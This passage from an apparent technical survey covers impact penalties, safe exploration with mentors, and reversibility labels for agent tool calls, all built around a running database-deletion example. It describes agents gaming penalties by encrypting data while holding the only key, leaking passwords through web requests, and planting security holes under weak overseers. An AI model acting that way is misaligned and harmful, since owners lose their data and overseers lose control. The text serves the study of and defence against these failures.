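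Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a larger test, a set of computer-generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and a separate score records damage to other patterns. The benchmark's first agents did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

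Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. The score compared the green patterns at the end of a run with those that would have existed without the agent. They replaced the many random goals of the earlier work with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from 100,000 steps of random exploration.

| Task | Side effects compared with an agent without a penalty | Task reward |
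|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few fragile cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more fragile cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These results show that a penalty can reduce side effects in a complicated world without anybody listing them and without making the agent worse at its task. The size of the reduction is less certain, because another set of runs on the first task with the same settings left just over half the side effects instead of 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which surprised the researchers. A crude penalty for every changed cell prevented more damage than AUP on some tasks, but it reduced the agent's reward more, and the agent usually got no reward when new cells appeared at random.

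None of these experiments shows how to protect something that exists only once. The agents learned over thousands of episodes or millions of steps, in environments that were repeatedly reset. Turner and colleagues note that AUP changes the policy an agent ends up with, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. In their first experiments, Krakovna and colleagues also chose the penalty weight that scored best on a hidden measure of safe performance. A designer who does not know which side effects to look for has no such measure. For the future-tasks method, they used a more realistic rule and chose the largest weight that still let the agent complete its task.

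### Learning what to penalise

An agent can learn from people which changes matter, instead of treating every change alike. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein that learns a separate reward function for side effects. The agent minimises side effects while staying close to the best possible performance on its task. With the faulty rewards for the database, keeping the data scores 5 points lower than deleting them, so the agent will protect the data only if it is allowed to give up at least 5 of its 105 points.

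This avoids converting harm into the same units as the task, but somebody still has to supply examples of harm. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) gets them from SafeLife, which can measure side effects at every step, and uses them to train a "virtual safety agent" that generalises to new tasks and settings. A live machine has no simulator to measure the damage, and a few examples of deleted files might not teach an agent to avoid leaking passwords.

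People also reveal what they care about through the state they leave the world in. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used this idea in their 2019 paper "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World". If a room is full of intact vases, the people who live there must have taken care not to break them.

Suppose that people who don't care about a database have a 1% chance per day of deleting it to free up space, while people who do care never delete it. If people didn't care, the database would have only a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 days, so surviving that long is strong evidence against indifference. It would have a 90% chance of surviving ten days, so surviving that long is hardly any evidence. This inference therefore works best for old things that somebody could easily have destroyed. It provides little evidence about a file created this morning, and it may overvalue old logs that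 nobody bothered to remove.

Krakovna and colleagues expect Shah and colleagues' method to interfere with changes that other people make, because it uses the starting state as its baseline. The method also needs a list of the world's features and misses anything left off that list, as do Zhang, Durfee and Singh's questions about side effects.

### Adjusting the weight during use

All these penalties need a weight, and a fixed one can be wrong when conditions change. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is working. Their penalty resembles AUP's, but the auxiliary goals are replaced by scores q_i from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. If a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

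Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

and the agent takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λ_t·Δ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each action, the weight changes to

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α).

Here ℓ_t is the harm that occurred, from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that average harm ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless and that the overseers score every other action differently from it.

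In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 software problems. The most thorough fix had a 50% chance of containing a planted security hole, and the least thorough was the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix with access to only four random files from the project. The last column below, an original calculation, shows what a designer would get by choosing randomly between "always use the default" and "no penalty", in proportions that give the same rate of planted holes.

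| Method | Fixes with a planted hole | Problems solved | Problems solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but it solved only one to three more problems out of 300 than the random mix would have. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the adjustable weight, but it only weakly suggests that the overseers could tell good fixes from bad ones. The adjustment is still useful, because a designer would need to know the rate of planted holes in advance to choose the right random mix. When that rate jumped from 20% to 80% and back, the method stayed within about two percentage points of its targets.

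Overman and Bayati also tested it on text-based games with ethical dilemmas. In one game, with a target of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% of steps and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In a grid world where the number of animals at risk changed with the seasons, they compared it with AUP at a fixed weight. When both methods harmed animals on about 22.5% of steps, the total reward was 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one.

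The update rule has a serious drawback for permanent losses. With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, the weight rises by 0.285 after a complete failure and falls by 0.015 after each safe action, so nineteen safe actions cancel the effect of one failure. The weight keeps falling if nothing goes wrong for a long time. In the software experiment, it reaches zero and the agent ignores its overseers. An agent in charge of the only copy of a database would not learn that its weight was too low until it had lost the data. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls long-run rates and is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

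### Whether measuring impact requires human values

Critics of impact penalties object that nobody can say how large an effect is without knowing what people care about. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for every kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a small amount of poison over one that releases a larger amount of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because the system shuts the plant down if the weight is high and releases the poison if it is low.

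Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat a more extreme example from Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI system's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and this noticeably shifts the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would have a trivial impact in comparison.

The database example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose clearing an old cache gains 4 points, deleting the database gains 5, and neither can be undone. Relative reachability penalises either action on its own by 0.5β. The agent will clear the cache only if β is below 8 and leave the database alone only if β is above 10, so no weight gives the right behaviour. If we chose the largest weight that still allows the task, the agent would delete the database.

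Naiff and Goel reply that people's sense of impact is easier to learn than their values as a whole. A designer can choose to overestimate effects, since this makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. The measure needs to be accurate mainly for small effects, because for large ones it only has to steer the agent away. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good will usually agree that it is a major event, and if they don't, the designer can use the highest estimate anyone gives.

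A rough ranking is enough for the cache and the database. If the designer judges the database twice as important and sets the charges at ⅔β for deleting it and ⅓β for clearing the cache, any weight β between 7.5 and 12 allows the agent to clear the cache and stops it from deleting the data. Nobody has to decide what the data are worth in points, but the ranking is still a judgement about value, and the penalty fails without it. The reply is stronger for tasks that require no irreversible action, where a high weight protects everything on the list with little effect on the agent's performance.

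Even then, the designer has to find a suitable weight for the penalty. A common suggestion is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to causing harm. If the penalties for the cache and the database are equal, no good range exists.

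A capable agent may also preserve its own options while removing other people's. If it encrypts the database and keeps the only key, it can restore the data in one step, so relative reachability falls by only 0.005 instead of 0.5, but the owner has lost access. Naiff and Goel make the general point that these measures depend on what the agent can reach, so a sufficiently powerful agent could have a large impact and still preserve its own abilities. The penalty also depends on the agent's beliefs. An agent that wrongly expects a backup to restore the data in one step would receive the same 0.005 penalty for deleting the data. This is one reason to label software tools by whether their effects can be undone.

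An impact penalty is therefore most useful when the agent can also ask people questions. The owner can exempt effects that the task requires, such as clearing the cache, and the penalty can cover the rest. Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask for feedback. The agent has to ask before it acts if the action is irreversible.

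## Learning in use when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent can ask before an irreversible action only if it recognises that the action is irreversible. In an unfamiliar environment it may not, and a reinforcement learning agent usually finds out what an action does by trying it. If there is only one copy of a database, a single try can destroy it. (The calculations about the database in this section are original to this reference, as are the numerical examples of the theorems' bounds.)

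### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same point with two environments. In one, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step and action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Suppose the database agent has two unlabelled commands, one that maintains the database and one that deletes it, and their positions are swapped between two machines. If the agent starts with the left-hand command 70% of the time, it has a 30% chance of deleting the database on one machine and a 70% chance on the other.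 No rule can bring the larger chance below 50%.

Over T steps, the agent therefore expects to lose about half the available reward on at least one of the machines. An agent's regret is the total reward it misses compared with the best policy. A learning algorithm succeeds by this measure if its regret is sublinear: it grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In this example, the average loss stays near one half however long the agent runs.

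Most theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assumption. Researchers often assume that the environment resets after every episode, or that every state can be reached from every other. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that measure, an agent that has deleted a database gets a perfect score, because nothing it could do now would earn more than zero reward.

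### The danger of exploring enough to be optimal

Even an agent that meets that lenient test can destroy itself. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study asymptotically optimal agents, whose performance approaches the best still available from their current situation in every environment a computer could simulate. They prove that, with probability 1, such an agent will make any given event either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

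The proof begins with an agent that has tried some sequence of actions nine times and will never try it again. Some computable environment has behaved exactly like the real one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth try. The agent would act the same way in both, so in the second it would never receive that reward and so not be asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, it has to keep trying every sequence of actions whenever the opportunity recurs, including sequences that might destroy it. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

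The theorem assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and that the real environment offers no way of getting near-maximal reward forever. Without the second assumption, which the researchers call "No Heaven", an agent might find such a reward and have no reason to explore further. They note that existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even where this assumption fails.

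The theorem gives no time limit, so destruction could be minutes or centuries away. "Inaccessible" can also mean something harmless. If the owner permanently withdraws the agent's permission to delete files, the event "the agent deletes the database" becomes inaccessible, and the theorem's conclusion holds even though the data is intact. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible without real incapacitation.

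The theorem also doesn't cover agents that stop exploring. In one of their examples, a safe button always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the risky button will always give 0, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the risky button once at the start is worthwhile, because it raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent presses it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks to the safe button and never finds out if the risky one starts giving rewards at step 200.

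An agent in a dangerous world therefore has to either accept that it may miss something good or get information from somewhere other than its own experiments.

### Exploring only where the agent can return

One source of information is what the agent already knows about getting back. Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only with policies that probably leave it a way home. The agent has a belief β, which assigns probabilities to different versions of the environment. It leaves a home state s₀ under an exploration policy, and at a random time T somebody recalls it. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

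E_β[P(the agent gets back to s₀ from its state at time T)] ≥ δ.

With δ = 0.98, the agent may explore only if it would have at least a 98% chance of getting back when recalled.

The agent must be able to follow the return policy using only what it knows. Suppose two versions of a server are equally likely. In one, command A restores a deleted database and command B wipes the backup. In the other, the commands are swapped. The database can be restored in both versions, but an agent that deletes it has only a 50% chance of choosing the right command.

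Planning with the average of the possible environments is also a mistake. Suppose a command to restore deleted data either always works or never works, and the agent considers these equally likely. In the average environment, the command works half the time, so repeating it eventually succeeds. In reality, the agent has only a 50% chance of getting the data back, however often it tries.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle into an environment. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a formula true. In the environment, each transition works only if its variable is true, so a way back exists for some assignment exactly when the formula can be made true.

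Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans in the average environment but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. It first finds the best policy for returning, then the most informative exploration policy that meets the stricter condition. Any policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but the algorithm rejects some safe policies. In one grid world, it treated a move's 20% chance of no return as 40%.

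The method was tested in a simulation of a rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, using real satellite measurements of the terrain. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and be unable to get out. The table shows how much each version reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) within 15,000 steps.

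| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious version learned more than twice as much. Requiring a 98% chance of return in the average environment did no better than having no requirement.

The algorithm makes a new plan after every step, with the rover's current position as its new home. The 98% therefore applies to each plan and not to the whole expedition. If each of 100 steps carried a 2% chance of getting stuck, the rover would have a 13% chance of completing them all.

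This approach suits a rover because the rover can see a slope before driving down it. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that learning about an action before taking it is critical for safety. A database agent can similarly check for a backup or read a command's documentation. If it has no such clues, a strict safety level prevents it from trying the command.

### Learning how to get back

An agent can also learn which states it can return from, although it usually has to get stuck first. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy returns the environment to its starting state. Before the agent takes an action, the algorithm estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. In the simplest case, this estimate is the probability of a successful reset. If the estimate is too low, the agent does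 not take the action and the reset policy takes over.

The method doesn't require human labels of what is reversible, but a person has to reset the environment when the reset policy fails. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated robot that could run off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward. Allowing the reset policy more attempts before a person reset the environment reduced manual resets further.

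Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. No manual reset can restore a deleted database that has no backup. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although a broken glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) does use labels. In its method, PAINT, the agent asks for an intervention when it predicts that it is stuck. A supervisor then resets the environment and labels recent states as reversible or irreversible.

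The supervisor needs to label only a few states in each run, because once the agent enters an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible too. The supervisor labels the middle state, then repeats this with whichever half contains the change from reversible to irreversible. In a run of 1,000 steps, about 10 labels are enough to find the first irreversible state. A classifier trained on the labels then predicts which new states are irreversible, and the agent calls for help when the predicted chance of reversibility drops below 50%.

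| Simulated task | Labels needed | Interventions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze with trenches | 3,260 | Regular resets every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug on a table | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed without flipping over | 8,748 | About 750 |

Methods that need a label at every step would have used 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million in the running task. PAINT also needed far fewer interventions than Leave No Trace in the mug and peg tasks. This saves a lot of work in a laboratory, where somebody can put the mug back. But most of the 80 interventions presumably followed a real mistake, and even one such mistake with a customer's database would be unacceptable.

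PAINT discourages irreversible states by giving them a lower value than anything the agent could get elsewhere. In the database example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 per step, "delete" has a value of −100 regardless of any bonus. This protects the database, but it would also stop the agent from clearing an old cache that cannot be restored. The method assumes that the best policy never needs an irreversible step.

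The labels must also be correct. A supervisor who wrongly believes there is a backup would label the state after the data is deleted as reversible. Xie and colleagues bound the resulting loss of performance, but the bound is loose. In the database example, rewards run from 0 to 6 and the penalty is 1. If the predictions are off by 1%, the bound allows a loss of 2 × 0.01 × (6 + 1)/(1 − 0.99)² = 1,400 points, although an intact database is worth only 100. They also warn that if an agent first meets an irreversible state late in training, the classifier may fail to recognise it, delaying the request for help.

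### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can avoid the first mistake by asking a mentor, either a person or another system, what to do instead of trying an unfamiliar action. Sublinear regret is impossible in general multichain environments, so *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, a 2019 paper by Maillard and colleagues, lets the learner request extra information and examines how much the learner needs.

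After their negative result, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to its mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into one lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and earned more than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The proof covers a very wide range of environments, but it doesn't establish how long learning takes. It also doesn't rule out a disaster when Mentee acts on its own, since Mentee may generalise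 badly from what the mentor showed it.

Kosoy gives stronger guarantees for a simpler setting. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor's behavior. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis that is still plausible, the mentor would sometimes take that action in the same state. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap, so an action that passes this test is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. If the action fails the test, the agent lets the mentor act.

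The mentor can otherwise be quite bad at the task. As long as it chooses the best action in each state with some minimum probability, the agent can approach optimal performance and do better than the mentor. Regret grows with the 3/4 power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the number of requests grows with the 1/4 power. Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000, or 3% of the maximum, with only about 32 requests. But the constants are large. They include the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so having 100 hypotheses multiplies both figures by at least 1,000, and the regret bound then exceeds the maximum possible loss.

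Kosoy and Maillard et al. both assume a finite number of states. Plaut et al. object that an agent with enough time could then ask about every state, whereas real-world situations never repeat exactly. They also report that both regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states. A folder of 30 files, each either present or gone, has more than a billion states. An agent that treats them all as unrelated would learn little from a mentor's advice about any one of them.

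### Transferring advice to similar situations

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states. Each state is a point in n-dimensional space, with one dimension for each feature of the agent's situation. At every step, the agent can ask the mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. The agent learns only from these answers and never sees a reward.

Regret here compares the agent with the mentor when both start in the same state and run separately. If the mentor keeps a database that the agent deletes, every later step without the data adds to the agent's regret. This measure is much stricter than comparing the two only in the states that the agent reaches.

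The agent can use old advice because of an assumption called local generalisation. If π_m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in s, the assumption is

|μ(s, π_m(s)) − μ(s, π_m(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖.

The left side is how much difference it makes to use advice given in s′ when the agent is in s. The right side is the distance between the two states multiplied by a constant L. Advice from a nearby state is therefore almost as good as advice for the current one. In the medical example, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk as a 3.1-millimetre spot.

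Whether this holds depends on how the state is described. Two servers may look identical except that only one has a backup, and a mentor would approve of deleting the database only on the server with the backup. A suitable description has to place these servers far apart. If it leaves out backups, both servers are at the same point and the assumption fails. The agent doesn't need to know L or construct the description itself, but it has to measure accurately how far its current state is from earlier ones.

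### Three reductions

Plaut and colleagues build their algorithm through three successive reductions, each of which turns one learning problem into another. The numbers below are for a million steps in two dimensions, with all constants set to 1 and a logarithmic factor left out.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** Standard algorithms can learn to predict the mentor's actions with very few mistakes if they see the right answer after every step. The new algorithm asks at random on 10% of steps, or 100,000 times, and learns only from those answers. This multiplies the number of mistakes by 10.
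2. **From making few mistakes to avoiding catastrophe.** Before acting on a prediction, the agent checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a state less than 0.01 away. If not, it asks and follows the advice. Covering the space in this way takes about 10,000 more requests. Each remaining mistake happens close to a state where the mentor did recommend that action, so it adds at most 0.01 to the risk of catastrophe. Ten mistakes add 0.1.
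3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** A catastrophe can cost at most a million steps of reward, with each step worth at most 1. An added risk of 0.1 therefore costs at most about 100,000 in total, or 0.1 per step.

The last reduction requires a proof because the agent and the mentor can end up in different states. The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. Local generalisation limits how far the two runs can diverge, which bounds the first loss by T times the added risk of catastrophe.

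In general, both regret and the number of requests grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

This exponent follows from the choices in the algorithm. The agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, and each adds a risk of at most T^(−2/(2n+2)). Multiplying these gives an added risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)), and multiplying that by T gives the regret.

Because the exponent is below 1, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks both fall towards zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for multichain environments with infinitely many states. But in high dimensions the exponent is so close to 1 that both fall extremely slowly.

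| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Average regret per step after a million steps | Steps needed to reach an average of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

The third column also gives the share of steps on which the agent asks for help, again ignoring constants. With ten features, the agent would still ask on about half of its steps after a million steps. At one step per minute, reducing that share to 10% would take more than a million times the age of the universe.

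These figures leave out a factor of log T in the regret bound, which is about 14 for a million steps. Including it raises the bound in two dimensions from 0.1 to about 1.4 per step, which is more than the agent could lose. The theorem therefore shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it does not predict how well a particular agent will do.

An average regret of 0.1 can also correspond to very different outcomes. The agent might lose a tenth of its reward at every step, or it might have a 10% chance of destroying the database early on and otherwise do as well as its mentor. For someone with only one database, the second is much worse.

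Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, and reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is an unsolved problem. The agent also has to observe its whole situation and know in advance a simple enough class of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of requests to the mentor, who would no longer have to cover the whole space of situations. The guarantee is also weaker than Kosoy's in one respect, because the agent only approaches the mentor's performance, even if the mentor is far from optimal.

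### Doing nothing when there is nobody to ask

Sometimes no mentor is available, for instance when an agent works overnight. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026; first appeared October 2025), the agent can abstain instead. In each round, it sees an input and either does nothing, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier, which earns at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited.

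The agent knows that its policy works for one fully familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input. Suppose a clean-up policy earns 1 on a familiar server and L is 10. Committing is then certain to be worthwhile on any server within a distance of 0.1. On a server farther away, committing may be good or disastrous, and the agent can find out only by doing it.

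Two impossibility results show why the agent needs caution and when caution isn't enough. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution doesn't help if every input is far away. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 point each time, in which case an agent that always abstains misses 1,000 points. Or each attempt might lose 999 points. The agent can't find out which is true without risking that loss, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

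Liaw and Plaut's algorithm falls between these extremes. It commits only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where its evidence does not already show that committing is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead. Liaw and Plaut prove that regret is sublinear if the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, although the bound again gets much worse as the number of dimensions rises.

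The algorithm limits the loss from each mistake but does not prevent all mistakes. Its assumption that inputs are independent matters even more when effects last, because it treats a disastrous action as a large one-off loss that doesn't affect the next input. Deleting a database fits this model only if somebody first converts all the future harm into a single finite number. Abstaining also has to be safe, and it isn't if the data will be lost unless the agent keeps renewing a storage lease.

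### What a mentor adds to comparisons

A rater who compares two segments states a preference between things that have already happened, in reality or in simulation. A mentor instead supplies an action for the agent's current situation, before any damage is done. Even hypothetical questions asked before deployment can cover only the dangers that a person or model has already identified, while an agent can ask a mentor for help in a situation that nobody anticipated.

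A mentor also doesn't have to quantify the loss. Some people expect an intact database to stay intact forever and a lost one to stay lost, so no combination of rewards and values can fit their comparisons. They can still choose "keep" when the agent asks. But this answer doesn't show how much better "keep" is, so if the agent later has to weigh a small risk to the database against a large benefit, it has to ask again or use comparisons that show how bad the loss would be.

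Having the mentor act can be safer than having them approve the agent's plans. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because these are complicated and unfamiliar, even if they could not recognise the danger. For example, an engineer might never think of copying a configuration file to a public folder. But if an agent proposed this as a quick way to share settings, the engineer might approve it without realising that the file contains a password.

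This protection disappears when the harmful action is one the mentor would ordinarily take. Suppose the mentor wrongly believes that a nightly backup exists and deletes the database to free up space. Kosoy's guarantee no longer applies, because it requires a mentor who never enters a trap. The guarantees for Mentee and for Plaut and colleagues' agent still hold, but they ensure only that the agent matches the mentor, so an agent that deletes the database exactly when its mentor would has zero regret.

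The mistake can also spread, because Plaut and colleagues' agent stores the mentor's answer and can reuse it in similar states without asking. After one wrong answer, it may treat deleting databases on similar servers as permitted. If the mentor sees the loss immediately, they can at least correct the next answer. But if an intruder uses a leaked password 500 steps later, the agent may have repeated the mistake many times before anyone knows the advice was wrong.

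## Labelling and testing actions before an agent is deployed

Because a mentor may discover a mistake too late, some of the checking has to happen before deployment. Agents built on language models act by calling software tools. A designer can label each call by whether anyone can undo its effects, train the agent to ask before it makes the dangerous ones, and test whether it does. (The calculations about the database in this section are original to this reference, as are the statistical bounds.)

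### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five reversibility classes.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there before | Act, then tell the owner |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
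| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take the effect back or make up for it | Never act without explicit permission |

R3 also covers changes to access rights, passwords and the availability of a service. Any call that the system doesn't recognise goes into R4.

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if somebody recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

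The class of a "delete" action therefore depends on who, if anyone, can restore the data. Deletion is R1 if the agent has saved a complete copy of the database and has permission to restore it, R3 if only an engineer can restore the backup, and R4 if there is no backup.

Disclosure always fails the third requirement. An agent that posts a password in a public folder can delete the post, but it can't erase what readers have already learned or copied. The state of the world includes what other people know, so deleting the post doesn't restore the earlier state.

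Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the recovery methods behind their labels. In one test, an agent created a database table and another user then added a row to it. Removing the table returned the database to exactly its starting state but also destroyed the other user's row. In another, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a later edit to a different paragraph. Merging the versions kept that edit, though a person still had to resolve edits to the same line. Restoring last night's copy of a customer database has a similar effect, since it undoes a deletion but loses every order placed since the copy was made.

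The tests also showed that one of the draft labels was wrong. Saving a change in Git, a version-control program, had been labelled R1, but the documented way to undo it lost information if the user was partway through merging two versions.

### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft labels for 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed.

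| Draft label | Tools rated | Same rating | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The overall match of 51% makes the draft look worse than it is, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, and these make up only 9% of the full list. Weighting each class by its share of the full list raises the match to about 74%. The agent has to ask first before using any tool rated R2 or higher, and the two sets of ratings agree on whether it has to ask for 74% of the tools in the sample.

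The disagreement about R1 is more worrying because R1 is the highest class in which an agent may change something without asking. The reviewer thought that 30 of the 31 tools in it belonged in a higher class.

None of this measures agreement between independent people. Sufi is a coauthor who saw the AI system's suggestions and approved most of them in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong because it did not account for an option that writes a file. To test agreement, several people would need to rate the same tools separately, with the same information about backups and permissions.

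Tool makers can also attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for 481 tools. The resulting classes differed from the draft labels for 118 tools, with 85 higher and 33 lower. Some of these differences come from the translation, because no combination of hints produces R2. Neither the hints nor the draft labels are ground truth, so the comparison can't show which is right. The first tools to check are the 20 for which an agent following the hints would act without asking, even though the draft label requires it to ask.

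Labelling calls one at a time can also miss what a sequence of calls does. Fetching a web page usually changes nothing, but an agent that has just read a password can leak it by including it in the web address. So once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software relabels as R4 any call that could send data outside, unless the owner has approved the destination.

They applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs. It would have paused the harmful call in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that call, while asking before every write would have paused it in 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, both approaches would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run. The recordings don't show whether people would have read the requests carefully or simply clicked "yes".

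### Scores and other classes

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores, from 0 to 1, how well an agent could undo a tool call. A person first lists which tools reverse or compensate for which others. Before each call that would change something, the program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it and scores each step of that sequence.

| Relation between the call and its undo | Score of the step |
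|---|---|
| Another call exactly reverses it | w |
| Another call reverses it if a condition, such as a deadline, holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call compensates for it with a loss ℓ, such as a fee | w(1 − ℓ) |
| It permanently uses something up | 0 |
| It has a side effect outside the system | 0 |

The weight w is the person's confidence in the entry. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. With w = 0.9, a compensation that loses 5% scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.72 and fails.

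Taking the minimum keeps several safe steps from hiding one irreversible step. But deleting an old log and deleting the only database both score 0, a weakness shared by the simplest reachability penalties. Losses can also add up unnoticed, since ten steps that each lose 5% still score 0.855.

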